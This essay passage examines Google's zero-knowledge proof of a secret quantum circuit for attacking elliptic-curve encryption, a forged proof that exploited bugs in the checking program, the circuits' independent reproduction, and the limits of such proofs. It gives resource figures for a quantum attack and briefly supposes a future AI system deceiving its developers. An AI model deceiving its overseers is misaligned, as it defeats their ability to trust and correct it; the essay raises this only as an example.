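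A commenter on Aaronson's post at first thought Google had published only the hash of an unknown circuit, which would have shown almost nothing. Gidney replied that the proof shows that the hash is of a circuit that passed the tests.

The 9,024 inputs are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so a faulty circuit could pass by luck. But the program accepts only a perfect score. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of all inputs would pass with probability

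0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

A circuit that was wrong on only 0.1% of inputs would pass with probability 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 8,000.

A determined cheat could beat those odds of 1 in 8,000. The program generates the test inputs from the circuit's own data, which replaces Ben's unpredictable swaps and prevents Google from simply choosing inputs on which its circuit worked. But a cheat could make a harmless change to a faulty circuit, get a new set of inputs and try again in private. If the circuit was wrong on 0.1% of inputs, this would take a feasible 8,000 or so attempts on average. If it was wrong on 1%, it would take more than 10³⁹, which is infeasible. The test therefore shows that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, as Babbush and colleagues claim, but it can't support a claim of 99.9%.

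Point additions that are correct 99% of the time are good enough for an attacker. The full attack uses 28 of them, so even if any error ruined the attempt, about three attempts in four would still succeed (0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.75), and the attacker could try again after a failure.

### What readers still had to trust

Getting from one point addition to the whole attack takes a formula, which is public and based on earlier work. Each of the 28 additions also needs three table lookups, at a cost of 2¹⁶ gates each. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is

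28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. Experts could check this for themselves. Other readers could easily confuse the two figures, and Bischoff gives "more than two million" gates as the cost of breaking the encryption, when that is the cost of a single addition.

The proof does not cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes. These assume that engineers can build a much larger version of Google's existing processors, with about one error per thousand operations and a control system that can react within 10 microseconds. Nobody has built such a machine, though many researchers would consider these assumptions standard.

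Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives a 70% chance that the circuit exists, a 95% chance that the formula is right if it does, and a 50% chance that the hardware estimates are right if both of those hold. The reader should then give the full claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 33%. A perfect proof that the circuit exists raises this to 47.5%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the hardware, and cryptography can't remove it.

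Some specialists still found the part Google kept secret plausible. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a cryptography mailing list discussion, one participant compared Google's numbers with earlier work and called them "not so surprising".

Readers also had to trust the proof system. Babbush and colleagues note the irony that it relied on elliptic curves, so the kind of large quantum computer they were warning about could one day forge the proof. A more immediate problem was that the checking program might contain mistakes.

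### A better proof that was false

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how Keegan Ryan, who works for the security company, forged a proof that Google's software accepted, about two weeks after Google's announcement. The forged proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which beat both of Google's circuits on every measure.

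Ryan's result came from flaws in the checking program, not from a discovery about quantum computing. The program didn't check the format of the secret circuit, so he could write Toffoli gates that it carried out but didn't count. His circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output, so he could erase information in a way that the rules for quantum circuits forbid. The circuit could add points in the simulation but would not have worked on a quantum computer.

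An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. But Ryan could have chosen any gate count, and if he had reported a believable count, such as 1.9 million, nobody could have told from the proof that it was false.

Google corrected the program and issued new proofs for the same circuits, so its scientific claim still stood. Until then, the proof had shown only that Google had either a good circuit or a way to get a false claim past its own program. Most people would have thought a good circuit much more likely, but because of Google's reputation rather than the mathematics.

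Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. This can still be an improvement, because outsiders can inspect a published program even when they can't see the secret. Ryan says he could find the bugs in Google's simulator only because Google had released it with thorough instructions.

### How long the secret lasted

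The French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits very similar to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), along with all the code needed to build them. Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. They need slightly more qubits than Google's but about a tenth fewer gates. The last column applies the formula for the full attack, which also needs about 16 more qubits than a single addition.

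| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 72 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 58 million |

Google's figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may be a little cheaper than the table suggests.

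Accounts differ on how long the secret lasted. Bischoff says it was only a few days. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days. Gidney, writing on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, calls it "almost exactly two months" and congratulates him on being the first to match the circuits. Google announced its result on 31 March and Gidney wrote on 1 June, 62 days later, or 63 counting both dates. Ryan's forgery came within weeks, but it revealed nothing about Google's circuits.

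Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. The step in adding points that takes the most computation is a kind of multiplication, and the team had already published a more efficient way of doing it in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and combined their techniques. Google would have had to withhold that paper too to keep the circuit secret.

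The resources needed for the attack soon fell sharply. On 30 May, Eigen Labs used Google's published checking program to start a public contest for better circuits, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). More than 100 people contributed, and in about two months they had a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million Toffoli gates. The contributors don't claim to have formally beaten Google's result, because Google counted resources somewhat differently. By October, somebody had reduced the number of qubits to 893 without exceeding Google's limit on gates (Ivezic, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, 2026).

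### Gidney's objections

Gidney gives three reasons to expect zero-knowledge proofs will fail to protect secrets like this, even when earlier papers don't reveal them. One is that announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He cites the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper.

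He also thinks that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two famous open problems in statistics after arriving late to a class and mistaking them for homework. In Bostrom's terms, the conclusion was itself an idea hazard. A good proof makes this worse by removing doubt that a solution exists. Researchers who hear only a rumour of a better circuit may not want to spend six months on something that might be impossible.

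Gidney's last reason is that the proof identifies who has the secret, so a criminal or a government could threaten that person until they revealed it. This risk mattered less in 2026, when nobody could have used the circuit, but he thinks it would be idiotic to publish such a proof once suitable quantum computers exist.

He concludes that "we should just publish openly," because the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks. Aaronson had also doubted that the secret would last. The situation reminded him of the physicists who stopped publishing on fission, but the cryptographers he most respected told him that decades of experience favoured publication.

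There is still a good case for having tried it. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier researchers seem to have demonstrated such proofs only on flaws that were already public, so nobody knew how well one would work for a new attack. Google tried it when failure would do little harm, since no existing machine could run the circuit. The bugs in the checking program could have caused a panic if they had first been discovered in a real emergency.

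The experiment also did much better at proving the claim than at keeping the details secret. The corrected proof gave outsiders strong evidence for a claim whose details they couldn't see, and Schrottenloher's work later confirmed that such circuits were possible. But the secret lasted two months. To protect anyone, it would have had to last until people had replaced the old encryption, for which Google's own target is 2029.

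### Claims that a computer can't check

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind needs a program that can check the secret and output yes or no. People must also agree beforehand that a "yes" would establish the claim. Point addition is ideal because everyone agrees on the correct answers.

Suppose a biologist claims that a secret change to a virus would cause a pandemic with at least ten million deaths. No program can work this out from a description of the change, because the answer depends on biology that nobody fully understands and on how governments and the public would react. The biologist could run an epidemic model on hidden figures and prove that it predicts at least ten million deaths. But this would show only that some set of figures gives that result, and the biologist could have chosen the figures to produce it.

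The same problem affects the four-step estimate used earlier, in which the claimant hid a 40% probability that a secret method works. The claimant could prove in zero knowledge that the hidden figure was between 20% and 60%. Even a flawless proof would be nearly worthless, because it would show only that the claimant had entered a number in that range.

Forecasts about AI are no easier to check. For example, there is no agreed test for the claim that a future AI system will deceive its developers once it is powerful enough. The system may not exist yet, and its behaviour might depend on circumstances that nobody has thought of.

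Some parts of a withheld risk argument could still be proved without revealing the dangerous details. Claims about software are the most promising, because a claimant might prove that a hidden input gives an attacker control of a computer running a published program. In biology, a claimant could prove that a published DNA-screening program flags none of 50 hidden sequences, but a laboratory would still have to test whether the sequences were dangerous.

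If an AI model is public, or its developer has committed to a hash of it, a researcher might prove that the model answered 80% of a hidden set of questions correctly. Trail of Bits notes that generating these proofs takes a lot of computation even for ordinary programs, so a large model would probably require a very large amount. The proof also wouldn't show whether the questions measured anything important. David Relman's alarm about a chatbot's answer rested on his judgement as a microbiologist, which nobody can write down as a simple test.

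Commitments and proofs could also help with redacted experiments. A laboratory could publish a hash of each test record on the day of the test, and later prove in zero knowledge that two of the five recorded tests had succeeded. It could not then hide the three failures by calling them hazardous. But a proof would still verify if the laboratory had never recorded the failures or had recorded them falsely.
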